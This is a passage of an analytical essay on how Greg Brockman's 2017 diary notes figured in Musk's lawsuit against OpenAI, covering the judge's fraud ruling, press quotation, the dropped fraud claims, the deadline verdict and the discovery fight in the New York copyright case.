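Private doubts become fraud only if a person deceives someone by what they say or wrongly leave unsaid. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The statements made public so far seem to support him, because none is a flat promise. In his September message to Zilis and his January 2018 email to Musk, he wrote of wanting to continue with the nonprofit and of trying their best to remain one. The message on November 6 was that they wanted more results in the nonprofit and would fundraise there.

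But someone can also lie about what he wants. If Brockman already wanted a for-profit without Musk when he wrote to Zilis in September, his message was misleading. The word "still" in the November entry suggests that he had wanted this all along, but it is weak evidence because he wrote it weeks later and could have meant the September message when he sent it. The evidence for November 6 comes from the same day, when Brockman recorded both that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that he had told Musk about their hopes for the nonprofit. Both could be true, since a well-funded nonprofit was his second choice, but the quoted lines show him telling Musk only about that choice.

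By January, the founders had been discussing an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created cryptocurrency, to raise the $10 billion. OpenAI says that this would have involved a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January. In an email among the trial exhibits, which confirms that he knew about the idea, Musk instead says he has considered it and "will not support it". If he also knew about the subsidiary, he had good reason to take "try our best" as a qualified hope.

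The timing is also a problem for Musk. Brunson, a legal expert interviewed by Fortune, said Musk needed to prove that he was lied to at the moment he donated. The notes are most damaging about what he heard on November 6, but by then he had already given OpenAI most of the money he would ever give it.

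## How the judge, the press and the trial used the notes

Gonzalez Rogers used the notes only in the fraud section of her legal analysis. OpenAI had argued that Altman and Brockman told Musk nothing false in late 2017 and early 2018, that Musk didn't rely on what they said, and that he sued too late. She refused to end the fraud claim on any of these grounds, but the notes mattered only to the first.

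### The January 15 order on fraud

The fraud claim depended on whether Altman and Brockman meant their assurances about the nonprofit. In her order, which is on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk. She cited two lines from the November 6 entry, one about what Brockman "cannot say" and one predicting that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him.

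At this stage the judge was deciding only what the notes could be read to mean, not which reading was best. She did not find that Brockman had lied, or even that he probably had.

The judge's summary of the "cannot say" line is also harsher than the line itself. She wrote that Brockman could not claim to be committed because this would be "a lie". Brockman wrote that it would be a lie "if three months later we're doing b-corp". She had quoted the full sentence earlier in the order, but anyone who reads only the fraud section will think he was already calling the statement false. She also did not mention the more careful statement he drafted in the next lines.

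The judge cited the September message about continuing with the nonprofit as evidence of what Brockman had told Musk, and described it as an email from Brockman to Zilis. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), which had corrected its own account of the email, describes it as one from Zilis to Musk about Brockman's view. That is more likely, because the same exhibit contains Altman's view in clipped wording that reads like Zilis's summary of a conversation. If Bloomberg Law is right, it is harder to hold Brockman to the exact words, because Musk was reading Zilis's report of what Brockman wanted.

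OpenAI also objected that Musk had given most of his money before anyone made these statements. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the timing affected his damages or the deadline for suing, not whether the statements could count as fraud. A false assurance is still fraud if it brings in only the last part of someone's money, but the victim can recover only what the assurance cost him, which for Musk was mostly rent.

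OpenAI's evidence that Musk had not relied on the reassurances included his own testimony. He said that in 2017 he "felt he was being tricked" and began to suspect that the others wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". The judge decided that suspicion was not knowledge. Musk had also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was", and he did keep paying, so a jury could conclude that he had relied on the reassurances.

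Whether Musk had sued in time was the closest of the three questions. To show that he should have known before August 2021, OpenAI pointed to the draft terms and the draft announcement that Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019, and to Microsoft's public $1 billion investment. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed little, and that Altman had told him investors "should never expect a profit". The judge left this question to the jury too, citing an earlier ruling that a party seeking to win on it without a trial has an "extremely difficult burden".

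In her background section, the judge mentioned that Musk wrote publicly in September 2020, eleven months before the cutoff, that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The remark looks worse for Musk than most of what OpenAI relied on, but she did not discuss it when she analyzed the deadline, where OpenAI's arguments concerned 2017 and 2019.

Musk's other surviving claims against OpenAI did not depend on the notes. For the charitable trust claim, the judge relied on Musk's testimony that he had attached conditions to his gifts. The constructive fraud claim survived because the trust claim did. The unjust enrichment claim rested on an alleged implied agreement between Musk and OpenAI. So the notes had a formal role in the case only while Musk pursued his ordinary fraud claim.

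### The replies in January

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Law that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders "made knowingly false assurances". His claim went further than the ruling, in which Gonzalez Rogers found a dispute for the jury to settle and described the evidence as "considerable" only when discussing what Microsoft knew.

OpenAI's first statement called the suit "baseless" and did not address the notes. Its January 16 post discussed them, but responded only to Musk's court filing and did not mention the previous day's ruling. The post placed passages from the filing above longer extracts from the notes, with the words Musk's lawyers had quoted marked in blue. This was an effective way to show selective quotation by an opponent, but a weaker answer to the judge, who had read the exhibits and quoted more of the notes than appeared in the filing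 passages OpenAI reproduced.

The comparison also shows that one cut by Musk's lawyers helped OpenAI. They ended the "correctly" line at "still wanting to do the for profit", leaving out Brockman's next words, "just without him", which the judge included. Those words are the most damaging part of the sentence, but Musk's lawyers may have dropped them because they suggest that a for-profit with Musk had been an option, which did not fit his account of himself as the nonprofit's defender.

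Much of the post was about Musk, not the notes. OpenAI said he had borrowed its researchers in early 2017 to work on Tesla's Autopilot and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. It also said that someone who had worked with Musk, contacted as a reference during the 2017 talks, warned that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. These claims, whether or not they are true, are not evidence of what Brockman meant in November 2017.

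### How the press quoted the notes

The January coverage mostly used short quotations, and the choice of quotation affected how readers would understand the notes. Bloomberg Law quoted the passage ending in "a lie" and placed it after the September email. It attributed the passage to the ruling and included the condition about the following three months, so the quotation was fair in those respects. But it left out the statement Brockman drafted next, and without that statement a reader would assume he was planning to hide something.

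Swift, writing for the legal news service MLex, highlighted the phrase "morally bankrupt" and thought the diary would probably be "a major problem" for the defendants. That was a reasonable forecast in January, when Musk was still claiming fraud.

Tom's Hardware made the strongest claim. Its headline said the journal seemingly outlined a "plot with Altman to oust Musk" in order to set up a for-profit business, and it quoted the line about getting "out from Elon". The passage, as the judge quoted it, does not mention Altman. In the conversation OpenAI published from the November 6 entry, Altman says he "would like E to stay on board, not go to war", and then that he would prefer to have Musk involved. The headline had some basis, since Brockman later testified that Altman took part in discussions about removing Musk. But the founders didn't remove him, and on this evidence Altman was the least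 eager of the three to see him go.

By May, reporters could hear Brockman explain the notes in person, and some became more cautious. The change is clearest in The Verge, where Lopatto (2026) compared two lines from the notes with Brockman's testimony about Musk's board seat. She came to accept his explanation of the "steal" line but did not fully accept his explanation of "making the billions". Her judgment is more useful than any of the January headlines because she treats the notes as separate statements, some of which have better explanations than others.

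Cohen's Wall Street Journal article had the most information about Brockman's journal itself, but it came out four months after the quotations began to circulate.

A week after Brockman first testified, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in the evidence so far. It quoted Gonzalez Rogers telling the court that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The notes could hurt Brockman's credibility even if no single line proved Musk's case.

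### Musk drops the fraud claims

The jury never had to decide whether the notes showed fraud, because on April 24, the Friday before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers granted Musk's request to "streamline" the case by dropping his fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that two claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk asked the court to award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

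Musk gave up the only claim for which the judge had used the notes, and there were sensible reasons to do so. His testimony about being "swindled" made it awkward to argue that he had reasonably believed the defendants. The charitable trust claim also did not require him to prove bad intentions, since the defendants could have broken the conditions on his gifts even if they meant well.

This changed how the notes could be used, because the jurors who heard "it was a lie" were not being asked to decide whether Brockman had committed fraud. His private thoughts in 2017 were poor evidence of the conditions Musk had attached to gifts that began in 2016. Molo still used the notes to attack Brockman's credibility and to portray him as a man who put his own wealth ahead of a charity.

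### The verdict on the deadline

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could reject its verdict. She accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

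The verdict is consistent with the January 15 order. In January, OpenAI had to show that no reasonable juror could side with Musk on the deadline, while the jurors in May only had to decide whether he was right, and they had heard far more evidence. Musk also had only two years to sue for unjust enrichment, compared with three for fraud, so that claim was on time only if he had no reason to know of the problem before August 2022.

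The notes could do little to help Musk here, because the jury was considering what he knew and the notes were about what Brockman wanted. At most, the line about not being honest with Musk suggests that Brockman was keeping something from him in November 2017, which might excuse Musk for not realizing it then. It can't explain why he still hadn't realized it after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, or after his own remark about Microsoft in 2020.

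Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a ruling on the notes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* points out that, because of the missed deadline, the court did not have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk called the verdict a "technicality" and insisted that "Altman & Brockman did in fact enrich themselves". He also accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf", the Inquirer reported.

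Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear how far the appeal had progressed by December 2026. To revive his case, he would first have to overcome the finding on the deadline, and the notes would help him no more with that than they did at trial.

### The New York copyright case

Lawyers for authors and news publishers, including the New York Times, had also read the unsealed notes. Their clients are suing OpenAI in New York, accusing it of copying their work to train its models. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider whether the use was commercial, among other factors, and the plaintiffs wanted the notes as evidence that it was.

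On January 30, 2026, the law firm Susman Godfrey (2026) asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI search the notes and hand over the relevant parts. The lawyers called the notes a "notebook", which makes them sound like work records. They had questioned Brockman under oath the day before and wanted to keep his deposition open until they had the notes.

Their letter added to the public text the words "What do I *really* want?", which Brockman had written before the question about reaching $1 billion. They make it harder to read that question as anything but personal. The letter was careless elsewhere, printing the sentence about flipping to a for-profit twice with different wording and leaving out what Brockman planned to tell Musk instead of "committed".

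The plaintiffs also overstated what the notes show. They argued that Brockman was on a "personal quest" for $1 billion when he led his team to "steal" their works, but none of the lines they quoted mentions books, news articles or training data. The notes are evidence that Brockman was thinking about money in 2017, and the plaintiffs needed other evidence to connect this with the copying.

OpenAI told the plaintiffs it might not be able to collect the notes, because press reports described them as Brockman's personal diary. The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had not claimed to have asked him for them. They cited a 2005 ruling against a company that had made a similar argument about a former employee's journal without asking him to cooperate. OpenAI then told the court that the demand was a "severe invasion of privacy" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation*).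 Brockman had a real privacy interest in hundreds of unpublished pages, but the plaintiffs were asking only for the parts relevant to their case, and OpenAI had put long extracts on its website less than three weeks earlier.

On March 9, Wang sided with the plaintiffs in a short order requiring OpenAI to produce portions of the journal and 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She said she would explain her reasoning in a later opinion.

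Her reasons for a related order in May give some idea of her thinking. She told OpenAI to hand over the *Musk* depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) quotes her as writing that the depositions were relevant to "OpenAI's commercialization efforts" and that the plaintiffs could use them as "prior inconsistent statements", meaning earlier testimony that contradicts what a witness says later. The order also covered the person OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026).

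OpenAI produced the transcripts without the exhibits, arguing that the order did not cover them. In early June, Wang gave OpenAI until 5 p.m. the next day to produce the exhibits or face sanctions of $100 a day, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026) reports. The exhibits mattered to the plaintiffs because Musk's lawyers had questioned Brockman about his notes at his deposition, and a transcript is hard to follow without the pages under discussion.

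The authors suing OpenAI may have used the notes in September, when they asked the court to rule on parts of their case without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that OpenAI's founders "had commercial ambitions from the outset" and cites something Brockman wrote in 2017. His words are blacked out in the public version, which does not identify the document. It could be the notes or an email. Since 2017 was more than a year after the founding, it is weak evidence about "the outset".

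The authors hardly need Brockman's notes to show that OpenAI is commercial now. Their brief describes a company preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $1 trillion, and they rely on other evidence to argue that training on books was commercial. The notes could matter more for the earliest copying. The authors say an OpenAI employee first downloaded books from the pirate site LibGen in October and November 2018, months before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. OpenAI could describe that as research by a nonprofit, but a 2017 note about "making the billions" would make that description harder to accept.
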